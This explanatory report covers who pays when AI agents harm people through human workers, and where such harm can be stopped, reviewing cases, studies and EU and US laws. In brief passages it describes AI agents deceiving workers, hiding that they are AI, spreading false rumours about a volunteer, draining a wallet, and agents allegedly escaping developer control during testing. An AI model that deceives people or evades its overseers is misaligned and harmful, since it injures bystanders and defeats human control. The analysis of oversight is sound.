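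Krook discusses a proposal to group a user's agents into an "algorithmic corporation" that could own money, sign contracts and pay fines. A court could then bankrupt the whole group, however many copies it contained. But the corporation could pay fines only from what it owned, and a deployer who expected it to be fined could give it just $100 and set up another one the next day.

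## Who pays: employers, deployers, developers and platforms

A fine goes to the state, so even a successful prosecution can leave an injured person with the hospital bills. The victim usually has to sue to recover the money. Civil claims are easier to win than prosecutions, because the victim only has to show that their account is more likely true than not, and most injury claims require proof of carelessness rather than a guilty mind. Civil claims also tend to have different targets, because a victim's lawyer looks for someone who can pay, even if the police found only the executor.

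Suppose an AI agent manages a café. The fridge is full, so the agent messages a barista to leave a tray of cooked chicken on a shelf overnight and put it in sandwiches the next day. The barista does both. A customer eats a sandwich and falls seriously ill. The customer's damages are $100,000, made up of $60,000 for medical bills and lost wages and $40,000 for pain and suffering. The company that owns the café is the deployer, and another company developed the agent.

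### Dividing the loss

To win a negligence claim, the customer must show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) summarises the state's general rule that everyone is responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill".

A well-known American test of reasonable care compares the cost of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Skipping the precaution is careless if

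B < P × L.

Suppose the café could pay $300 a year to have a person confirm every food-storage instruction, and this would prevent a 1 per cent annual chance of a poisoning that causes $100,000 in harm. The expected loss without the check is $1,000 a year, so the café should have paid for it.

In this example, a court finds the café company 50 per cent at fault for having no such check, the developer 30 per cent for selling the agent to kitchens without testing it on food safety, and the barista 20 per cent for ignoring basic hygiene training. These shares are invented, and a real court could easily choose others. Many places also make sellers of contaminated food liable even if they were careful. The example leaves out that rule because it would help this customer but not someone hurt by an agent in another business.

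If the barista is an employee, the café company is vicariously liable for the barista's carelessness at work and also liable for its own, so it bears $70,000 and the developer bears $30,000. Andon Labs would be in the café company's position because it employs the staff of its shop.

Under joint liability, a court can order any one of those responsible to pay the customer the full $100,000. If the café company pays it all, it can then claim $30,000 from the developer, a right lawyers call contribution.

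The customer could also sue the barista. But California's Labor Code requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer by obeying directions, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed at the time that the directions were unlawful. A barista who trusted the agent would probably pay nothing in the end. One who followed the instruction knowing that it broke the food safety rules could lose that protection.

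### Contractors and missing deployers

Now suppose the agent hired the barista for one weekend through a labour marketplace. Businesses are generally not vicariously liable for independent contractors, so the barista owes $20,000 personally. The café company still owes $50,000, because hiring a contractor doesn't excuse its own carelessness.

If the barista has no money, joint liability protects the customer. The café company and the developer cover the missing $20,000 in proportion to their shares, which brings their totals to $62,500 and $37,500. Under several liability, which some places use instead, each party pays only its own share, so the customer would lose the $20,000.

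The deployer may also be impossible to find. The café might be a weekend stall that someone set up through an agent, using a false name and a prepaid card. The developer and the barista would then have to cover the deployer's half as well.

| | Deployer pays | Developer pays | Barista pays | Customer's loss under several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barista is an employee | $70,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
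| Contractor who can pay | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Contractor who can't pay | $62,500 | $37,500 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Deployer missing, contractor can pay | $0 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Deployer missing, contractor can't pay | $0 | $100,000 | $0 | $70,000 |

The three payment columns assume joint liability. California applies joint liability to financial losses and several liability to pain and suffering. Under California's rule, if the deployer is missing and the contractor has no money, the developer would owe all of the $60,000 in financial losses but only 30 per cent of the $40,000 for pain and suffering, so the customer would receive $72,000.

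Under joint liability, a developer that is 30 per cent at fault can end up paying for the whole loss. This gives developers a strong reason to care who uses their agents, though it can be unfair to a developer whose mistake was minor. Several liability avoids that unfairness but leaves the customer, who did nothing wrong, with the unpaid part of the loss.

The labour marketplace is easy to find and could also be sued. But it didn't write the storage instruction and usually isn't the worker's employer. American federal law also generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. A claim would be stronger if the marketplace had itself been careless, for example by giving an anonymous deployer a badge that led the barista to trust them. Under joint liability, the marketplace could then have to pay all the damages even if it were only 5 per cent at fault.

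### When close instructions make a contractor an employee

A contract that describes the barista as an independent contractor doesn't settle the matter. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which looks at the actual relationship instead of the label. By its test, an agent is an employee if the principal is entitled to decide how the work gets done, even if the principal rarely does so. ("Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone who acts for another.)

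An AI manager can control how people work in unusual detail. A barista who gets a message for every step and has to send a photo after each one has less freedom than most employees. If a court treats the software's control as the deployer's, it could classify contractors supervised this closely as employees and hold the deployer liable for their mistakes. A stranger who accepts one errand and decides how to do it is much more likely to remain a contractor.

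The café company may also be liable for choosing an obviously unsuitable contractor. Courts don't let a business pass certain safety duties on to a contractor.

### When the barista's act breaks the chain

The developer might argue that the barista, not the software, poisoned the customer. A later human act can break the chain of causation between someone's carelessness and an injury, but courts usually require more than an ordinary mistake. Lawyers often ask whether the later act was free, deliberate and informed.

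It is careless to sell or use an untested AI manager because people may follow its bad instructions, so a barista who follows one without realising the danger wouldn't break the chain of causation. If the chicken smells bad the next morning and the barista serves it anyway, the barista is more to blame. The court might raise their share from 20 to 50 per cent, but the developer and the café company would probably still owe something, because it is also foreseeable that tired workers will ignore a warning sign.

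A barista who knows that the chicken is dangerous and gives it to a customer out of spite would probably break the chain of causation. The developer would then owe nothing, and the café company might not be liable either if the court decided that the barista acted on a private grudge rather than as part of the job.

A deployer that keeps executors ignorant therefore weakens its best argument about causation. Splitting the job between one barista who leaves the tray on the shelf and another who makes the sandwich would make both less likely to refuse, but it would also make it harder to call either one's act informed.

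### The same harm without a barista

Suppose instead that the café is fully automated. The agent turns off the fridge overnight to save electricity, and a machine makes the sandwich. There is no barista to take 20 per cent of the fault. If the café company and the developer keep the same relative shares, they owe $62,500 and $37,500.

Neither can point to a human act between the software and the injury, so they may try to blame the software itself. California has barred that defence since 1 January 2026. Under AB 316, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The customer still has to prove negligence or some other ground for liability.

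Defendants also keep their other arguments, including causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people. AB 316 is therefore most useful when an agent acts through machines. In the café with a barista, the developer can't blame the AI but can still ask the court to raise the barista's share of the fault. This could encourage defendants to blame the worker, as Elish feared, particularly under several liability, where each percentage point moved to a contractor reduces what they owe. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis lists a federation of labour unions among the bill's supporters, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet among its opponents.

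### Ayres and Balkin's risky agents

Vicarious liability has a gap when the manager is software. Suppose the agent falsely told the barista that the shelf was refrigerated, and the barista had good reason to believe it. Suppose also that the café company had a sensible checking system and the developer had tested the agent properly. If the barista, the company and the developer were not careless, the customer can't win an ordinary negligence claim and bears the whole $100,000 loss.

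If a human manager had carelessly made the same mistake, the café company would have been vicariously liable. The law doesn't treat an AI manager as a person, so it can't commit a legal wrong, and the company can't be vicariously liable for one. Replacing the manager with software would therefore move the loss from the company to the customer.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care in this way. They compare AI programs to agents who act for a principal, create risks and have no intentions. Courts would judge an AI system's conduct by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and hold the people and organisations behind it responsible. A reasonable manager would have checked that the shelf was cold, so the café company would pay.

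Ayres and Balkin also propose that, where a legal rule depends on intention, courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The law sometimes requires proof of what a person actually thought because a stricter rule might frighten people out of speaking or acting freely. They argue that today's programs have no liberty to protect and can't feel that fear.

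Designers would have to reduce risks through testing, safeguards and updates, and those who host a program for others would have to make it reasonably safe for ordinary use. If one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third offers it to customers, each company's duty would depend on its role.

The essay leaves some doubt about whether the careful café company would have to pay. When Ayres and Balkin compare AI users to employers, the company pays for the agent's mistake however careful it was. But when they discuss false statements by language models, they would hold designers liable only for negligent design or training, and users only if they failed to take reasonable care. Under that approach, the customer would again get nothing. The comparison with employers deals with this gap much better.

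The main objection is to the words "without intentions". *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments in which autonomous agents pursued goals persistently and developed their own strategies. It proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the paper separates whether an AI system is a legal person from how the law assigns intent and responsibility for what it does.

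This matters little to the poisoned customer, because negligence doesn't require intention. It would matter more if the agent had found out that the shelf was warm and lied so that the barista wouldn't refuse. A claim for deceit normally requires proof that someone knew a statement was false, and treating the lie as merely an unreasonable message seems to miss what was wrong with it. But Ayres and Balkin would let courts ascribe intentions to a program, and Gervais and Nay also want people or institutions to answer for the program, so the two approaches are close in practice.

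A simpler alternative is to make the developer or deployer strictly liable for any injury the agent causes. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) warns against applying strict liability to all AI harms. It could, for example, make a safe AI manager more expensive to use than a more dangerous human one.

Developers may also say that nobody could have foreseen the particular way an agent went wrong. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that accepting this excuse would misplace responsibility. As with moral blame, it should be enough that the developer could have expected mistakes of that general kind.

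### Moffatt and Mobley

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot wrongly said that passengers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

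Moffatt was in a sense both executor and victim, because he bought the tickets himself after reading the chatbot's advice. The tribunal held that he reasonably relied on that advice, even though another page on the site had the correct rule. The small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but it supports the customer's case against the café company.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court is considering whether the company that supplies the software can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims that the software had a discriminatory effect. Federal job discrimination law covers "any agent" of an employer,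 and Lin accepted that Workday could be one if its software took part in decisions instead of mechanically applying employers' criteria.

Workday replies that employers make the decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". This argument resembles the developer holding the barista responsible, although a recruiter who can reject a recommendation is closer to an approver than an executor.

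Chang argues that employers can delegate the screening and still keep the control that agency law requires, because they can reconfigure the software, overrule its results or end the contract. If courts accept this, employers will find it harder to claim they had no control over what the software did.

The case is far from a verdict, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminated. In May 2025 Lin let applicants aged 40 or over join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports a later ruling that claims under California law could also go ahead. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and refuse permission for wider class actions, arguing that no evidence shows its AI features scored most of those who joined. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

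Even a victory for Mobley would help the poisoned customer only indirectly. Workday could be liable as an agent because discrimination law expressly covers agents, while the customer would have to rely on negligence or product liability law.

### European product law

A customer in the European Union may soon have a stronger claim against the developer. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, applies to products put on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it makes manufacturers liable for injuries that their defective products cause, even if they took reasonable care. Older products remain under the previous rules, so the agent's release date could matter.

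The customer must still prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the illness. But a court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it, provided the customer shows that it is likely.

The directive also gives the developer less reason to blame the barista, because a third party's contribution to an injury doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If the agent was defective, the developer could owe this customer the full $100,000, although it might recover some of that from the café company under national law. In California, by contrast, the barista's fault could reduce what the developer owes for pain and suffering.

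Human execution could still help the developer, because instructions that a person carries out may count as information rather than a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice, not in the physical newspaper. The new directive also excludes information as such from its definition of a product.

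A developer could argue that its agent likewise only gave the barista bad advice. The customer could reply that the software is meant to produce safe instructions. That seems the better argument, but courts haven't settled the point. The developer couldn't say the agent only gave advice if it had turned off the fridge itself, so an agent that acts through people may be harder to treat as a defective product than one that acts through machines.

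EU law will provide less help with claims against careless deployers. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and has since done so. A customer who sues the café company for negligence must therefore rely on national law.

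### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had built the agents and was running them itself, so it was both developer and deployer, and the agents needed no human executors. There was no worker or customer to share the blame, so the case depends on OpenAI's own decisions.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that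 every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state is suing under its laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance; the nuisance law protects rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, any profits from the alleged violations, and up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. It isn't seeking compensation for Hugging Face.

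The penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted a violation for each person who saw a misleading statement, and a million people saw one, the maximum would be $5 billion.

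No court has ruled on the allegations in California's suit. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes an earlier case, filed in June, that seeks damages and includes claims of negligence and strict liability. That case may therefore be more informative about who pays for injuries.

### Dogs, wolves and agents without owners

In *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Harvard law lecturer Jordi Weinstock suggests borrowing from the law on animals, which has long dealt with harm by creatures that can't be sued. He sorts AI agents by how dangerous they are and how closely they are tied to someone responsible. Air Canada's chatbot is a Pomeranian, because it could do little harm and had a clear owner. A military AI system is a pit bull, dangerous but owned. A fox does limited harm and has no owner, like an agent that spread false rumours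 about a volunteer who had rejected its code. A wolf is dangerous and has no owner, like an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet.

The café's agent has a clear owner as long as the customer can find the café company. Under traditional English and American law, the keeper of a wild animal was strictly liable for the harm it did, but the keeper of a tame one was strictly liable only if they knew it was dangerous. The rule for tame animals would treat the café agent's first mistake differently from a repeated one. If the company learned in March that its agent had told staff to keep milk on a windowsill, it could hardly claim that it didn't know of the danger when the agent made a mistake with chicken in April.

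The comparison to a dog fits autonomous agents better than those that work through people. A dog bites the victim directly, but the AI manager acted through a barista, so a court would still have to decide how much of the fault was the barista's.

To deal with agents that have no owner, Weinstock suggests that agents carry identification, much as dogs wear collars. A bank's website, for example, could refuse any agent that doesn't identify its owner. He is also open to giving AI agents a limited legal status, like that of companies, so that people could sue them. Shruti Rajagopalan is more sceptical. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, because companies and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace.

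Finding the right agent may be difficult. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that AI systems can copy, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent may be many running copies of several models. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) notes that the debate over who should pay, and under what standard, assumes that someone can identify the responsible party. The post favours the algorithmic corporation, which Krook also discusses.

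The party responsible for a harm may not have enough money to pay for it. Compulsory insurance could cover the shortfall. If one café in a thousand poisoned a customer each year, at an average cost of $100,000, insurance would cost each café about $100 a year, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. The customer could then collect from the insurer even if the café that deployed the agent had disappeared.

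## Where harm can be prevented, and who holds each point

In the letting company's case, the developer, the company, the marketplace and the stranger in the basement each had some chance to prevent the power cut that put the neighbour in hospital. Each held a control point, a place in the chain from goal to action where someone can stop, change or record what happens.

| Control point | Who holds it | What it can detect | How it fails | Equivalent for an autonomous agent |
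|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | Developer | A harmful goal or step | The model lacks a fact or misjudges it | The same |
| Limits on money and hiring | Deployer | Unusual spending or unapproved hiring | Harmful steps can be cheap, and the deployer may want the harm | Limits on accounts, software and computing |
| Job posting | Marketplace | Openly dishonest tasks | Each part of a harmful plan can look harmless | None |
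| Identity checks | Marketplace, banks | Who controls an account | A real name doesn't reveal a purpose | Login checks |
| Instruction | Deployer | A dangerous or unexplained step | Nobody compares it with the rest of the plan | No message to a person, but software can check commands |
| Act | Executor | Conditions on the spot | The executor lacks context or needs the money | Sensors and automatic cut-offs |
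| Payment | Marketplace, banks | One payer behind several tasks | It usually comes after the act | No wage, though the agent may buy services |
| Record | Everyone holds a part | Who knew and did what | Records are missing, altered or scattered | Software logs |

An AI agent that acts through people has to hire, instruct and pay them. These steps give outsiders more chances to notice the plan than they would have if the agent cut the power itself through a networked switch.

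Several weak checks can be strong together, but only if they rely on different information. Five checks that each miss half of all harmful plans will together miss about 3 per cent if they fail independently. If all five depend on the wording of the same job posting, they will tend to miss the same plans, and close to half could get through.

### Refusal by the model and limits set by the deployer

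The developer can train a model to refuse harmful goals and to look for dangers before it arranges physical work. This is the earliest control point and often the one where the most information is available, because the text the model works from may contain the whole plan. This control failed in the basement case because nothing in the request looked wrong and the agent never opened the email about the shared circuit.

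The deployer can use the program that surrounds the model to limit what the agent does. Zhu and Cai list some of the usual tools, including cost limits, approval gates and credential brokers, which control the agent's access to passwords and accounts. For an agent that hires people, the deployer could also restrict hiring to a list of known tradespeople, or require approval for any job that affects gas, water or power. Either rule probably would have helped the neighbour, but a spending limit would not have, since the job cost only $40.

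*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* recommends building a similar rule into the software that connects agents to marketplaces, so that a human must explicitly approve high-risk tasks. This would protect deployers who didn't think to set a limit.

Such limits guard against mistakes but not against a deployer who wants the harm, because that deployer can approve it. Only people outside the deployer's control can stop a malicious plan, so the developer, the marketplace and the executor matter more in criminal cases than in accidents.

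### A screening test on 303 postings

A marketplace can review postings before workers see them. RentAHuman seems to have done little of this review in February 2026. Mehta and Deshkumar found that postings asking for 100 new accounts with shared passwords stayed online for their full run.

The researchers tested whether seven simple rules would have caught the abuse they had found. The rules were based on features such as wording about creating accounts, shared login details, requests for confidentiality, and many places at low pay. Together, the rules flagged 52 of the 303 postings (17.2 per cent). The researchers counted 51 of those as abuse and one as a false alarm, and report that the rules missed no abusive postings.

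A marketplace shouldn't expect the same result on new postings, because the researchers wrote the rules after reading and labelling these. Suppose three abusive postings came from one person who always misspells "interview". A rule that flags the misspelling would catch all three, but the misspelling is one person's habit rather than a general sign of abuse. Some of the seven rules may have this weakness, since one flagged a single posting and another flagged two.

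The researchers could still choose rules that suited the labels, although they say that finishing the labels first prevented circularity. Doing so did keep them from choosing the initial labels to suit the rules, but the rules later affected the labels too. The researchers classified two postings that one coder had considered borderline as abuse after the rules flagged them and the researchers reviewed them again. If those two had counted as harmless, there would have been three false alarms.

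The unexplained gap between the study's two counts of abuse matters more. If only the 33 to 35 postings in the six classes were abusive, at least 17 of the 52 flags, or about one in three, were false alarms.

False alarms will probably also increase as a marketplace grows. The rule about many openings at low pay produced 35 flags, far more than any other rule, and 34 of them counted as abuse. But plenty of honest work, such as surveys and photo collection, offers many openings at low pay. A fair test would apply the same rules to later postings and have people label those postings without knowing which ones the rules had flagged. The listings that YeckehZaare collected in May could be used for this.

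Screening can still be worth doing even if it performs much worse than this. If a marketplace received 10,000 harmless postings a month and the rules flagged 2 per cent of them, its staff would have 200 to check, which would take about 17 hours a month at five minutes each.

A marketplace can catch more by comparing postings than by checking each one alone. No rule applied to one posting at a time would have caught the request to turn off switch 4. JURIST describes an agent that asks one stranger to report when a person leaves a building each morning, another to photograph an address that person visits, and a third to note which car is parked outside at night. Each errand looks ordinary, but software that compared the names and addresses in one account's tasks could alert staff that someone may be tracking a person.

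### Checking who is hiring

A worker who accepts a task from an agent may not know who they are contracting with. JURIST suggests that it could be the agent's developer, the company that owns the account, or the platform itself. A marketplace could settle this by requiring a verified person or company to take responsibility for every account that hires, so that an injured person would know whom to sue.

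RentAHuman already turns some people away at sign-up. When the lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary registered from Iran, the platform said its tasks were not available there and cited no law. A filter by country is easy to run, but it excludes many harmless people and doesn't show what a task is for.

Identity checks on posters have drawbacks too. Someone leaving a violent partner may have good reason to hire help without giving their name to a stranger. The marketplace could verify the name and keep it private unless a court asks for it, but a database of names is a target for thieves.

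Identity checks deter people who fear getting caught, but they do little to prevent harm from an honest company's careless agent. The letting company, for example, would have passed any such check.

### What an executor needs to be a real check

The instruction is the deployer's last good chance to prevent harm, and the executor is the last person who can. "Turn off switch 4" gave the executor nothing to check. To be a real safeguard, an executor needs:

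- to know that an AI system is directing the work
- to know what the task is for
- a human to contact who can stop it
- the right to refuse without losing pay
- protection when reporting a concern

In its message, the agent could have told the executor that it was software working for the letting company, that an electrician needed the power off in one flat, and that they should stop and phone a named member of staff if anyone else might be on the circuit. It could also have said that the company would pay for the visit either way. The executor would then have had a reason to check whether anyone else was on the circuit, and little reason to ignore signs that someone was.

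An executor who knows that software chose the step can reasonably ask whether anyone has checked it. The refusal experiments give mixed evidence on whether people act differently when they know this, but disclosure takes little effort, and the executor has no other way to find out.

Stating the purpose is harder, because it can reveal private information or spoil a surprise party. A broad purpose is often enough, such as "preparing a room for an event". The stated purpose may also be false, but for risky jobs a named person at the deployer could confirm it. A false statement would then be evidence against that person, who could no longer say that the agent had chosen the method on its own.

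The contact must be someone who can see the plan and has the authority to stop it. If a company's agent issues 1,000 tasks a week and 5 per cent lead to a six-minute call, the calls would take five hours of staff time a week, which most businesses of that size could afford. But the call has to reach someone while the executor is still waiting, and a line that another agent answers would not be an independent check.

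The marketplace could pay an executor who refuses a task for travel and time, and pay the rest if a reviewer agrees that the executor's worry was reasonable. Paying in full for every refusal would tempt some people to accept jobs and then refuse them. If an executor gets $10 for refusing a $40 task and one task in 20 is refused, refusals cost an average of 50 cents per task. If one in four were refused, the average would be $2.50, and the deployer would have reason to check for problems with the tasks or the workers.

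Protecting workers who report concerns means they don't lose their account, rating or next job for doing so. The report must also reach someone who can see related tasks, since one errand is weak evidence on its own. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so a marketplace might pause a task for a short check before suspending the poster.

These conditions make executors slower and more expensive. If executors cost too much, deployers may buy machines instead and lose the delay and the witnesses that people provide. It makes sense to require more for work on electrical systems, medicines or people's homes than for watering a tree. Mehta and Deshkumar similarly suggest requiring human approval only for postings above a set level of risk, based on price, category and the number of workers.

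### Payment

Payment usually comes after the act, so blocking it can't prevent that act, though it can prevent the next one. A marketplace that requires the money before it publishes a task can check the payer before anyone acts. It can also notice when one payer is behind several tasks that seem unrelated, which no individual worker can see.

RentAHuman releases a payment automatically once someone marks the task complete, according to JURIST, and the money moves through ordinary cards and bank transfers. Banks and card companies could therefore block payments for harmful tasks too, but these would be hard to spot because a $40 payment to a stranger looks much like any other.

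Workers also need protection from posters who take their work and don't pay, as happened to one of the researchers who studied RentAHuman. Mehta and Deshkumar propose that once people have applied for a task, the poster shouldn't be able to close it without paying or formally rejecting each applicant. Without a rule like this, a right to refuse without losing pay would help workers little, because even those who do the job may get nothing.

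If a task looks suspicious after an innocent worker has finished it, the marketplace should pay the worker and freeze the poster's account. Withholding the wage would punish the person most likely to help an investigation.

### Why people can't review every step of a fast agent

Checking each step becomes impractical when an agent acts faster than people can read. Reviewing the about 17,600 recorded actions in the July attack on Hugging Face at two minutes each would have taken 587 hours, and keeping up would have required at least six reviewers on duty day and night. Most of the actions would also have meant little to a reviewer who saw them separately.

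Human execution makes review more practical. Ten executors who each take half an hour per step produce 20 steps an hour, which one reviewer could check in 40 minutes. But few people could do that all day without starting to approve steps they haven't properly checked. Reviewing only the riskiest step in every 20 would take two minutes an hour, but a person or software would first have to identify that step.

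The faster an agent acts, the more its deployer has to rely on limits set in advance. A program that calls another program through a well-defined interface must name an operation and its details, so the receiving service can check who is calling, reject malformed requests and record each call. Zhu and Cai argue that such calls are easier to police than an agent's clicks on a screen. A text message to a courier has even less structure than a click.

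Zhu and Cai also say that a laboratory system restricted to approved procedures behind safety interlocks may deserve more trust than an agent whose work seems less consequential but who has unrestricted network access. They recommend letting an agent do more only as evidence grows that people can detect its failures, recover from them and keep control. By that standard, an agent that can hire anyone for anything has very broad powers, even if it can't do physical work itself.

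### What European law requires

Two EU laws could require some of these protections, but neither had a stranger hired by software mainly in mind.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. A high-risk system's provider, usually its developer, must design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell workers before using such a system in the workplace.

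These duties are not yet in force. According to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as machinery. The standalone systems include software for screening job candidates. The original date for these systems was 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

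The list of high-risk uses also covers managing workers and access to self-employment, so it may cover contractors. An agent that ranks applicants for an errand could count as high-risk, while one that takes the first person to accept might not. It is unclear how the rules apply to a general-purpose agent that starts hiring on its own. A family that uses an agent to plan a party would have none of the deployer's duties, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. The human overseer watches the system for the deployer, and a stranger who carries out the system's instructions has no right under these rules to learn the plan.

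A simpler rule already requires systems meant to interact directly with people to be designed to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm COBALT confirms that the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. These duties don't depend on whether someone is an employee, so they probably cover a stranger who exchanges messages with an agent. An agent that hid from job applicants in Stockholm that it was AI, as Luna did in San Francisco, could now breach them. It is less clear whether a job posting alone counts as direct interaction.

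Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive, the EU's law on work through apps and websites, into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists with those three.

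The EU directive gives platform workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Platforms must also provide a contact person and give written reasons for refusing to pay. Self-employed workers have these rights too. Where the facts show that a platform controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

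This comes closer to the conditions for a real check than the AI Act does, but it has two gaps for human-executed loops. The duties fall on the platform, even though the deployer's agent gives the instructions. And a site that only lets posters and workers find each other, without organising the work, may not count as a platform at all. RentAHuman has a weaker case for being excluded on that ground, because it handles payment and lets agents search for workers by skill and price. In the 23 countries that missed the deadline, workers generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until national law implements it.

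Neither law requires anyone to tell an executor what a task is for. A separate EU directive protects employees and self-employed people who report certain breaches of EU law, including in food safety and data protection. It would often not protect someone who reports an odd errand whose purpose nobody knows.

### State laws on automated managers

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but some states have begun to regulate automated managers. On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act (text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer must also give the employee a written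 notice with contact details for a human.

Andon Labs would probably meet the review requirement if it dismissed someone the way it did in August, because its staff reviewed Luna's recommendation. But the law doesn't cover ordinary instructions, so it wouldn't protect a barista whose AI manager says to leave chicken on a shelf, unless the manager later tried to dismiss the barista for refusing.

The law also doesn't clearly cover a stranger hired for an errand. An earlier version of the bill applied to independent contractors, and the legal site Mondaq expected it to cover gig platforms. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that later amendments changed "worker" to "employee" and removed most references to "deactivation", which means shutting a worker out of an app. The final law still defines "employ" broadly, as "to engage, suffer, or permit to work", so a closely supervised contractor might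 argue that they are an employee.

Enforcement may also be weak. The penalty is $500 per violation. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says workers can't bring their own lawsuits under the law, which leaves enforcement to the labour commissioner and public prosecutors.

Other states focus on disclosure. A Colorado law will replace an earlier, stricter one on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. It will require employers to tell workers about AI tools that guide hiring, promotion and dismissal, according to *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). In New Jersey, unions are campaigning for the Fair AI Regulations at Work Act, which had not left committee as of late September (Gelman, *Not Fired by a Robot*, 2026). In November, lawmakers there were still considering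 four bills on AI in employment, housing and insurance (Brodner, *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*, 2026).

| Law | Applies from | Does it cover a stranger hired for one errand? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, telling people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Probably, if the agent messages them |
| AI Act, high-risk employment uses | 2 December 2027 | Possibly, if a business uses the agent to select or manage people |
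| Platform Work Directive | 2 December 2026, where national law is in place | Probably, if the marketplace organises the work |
| California SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | Probably not, unless the stranger counts as an employee |
| Colorado's AI law | 1 January 2027 | Doubtful, since the notices come from employers |
| New Jersey's proposed act | Not yet law | No |

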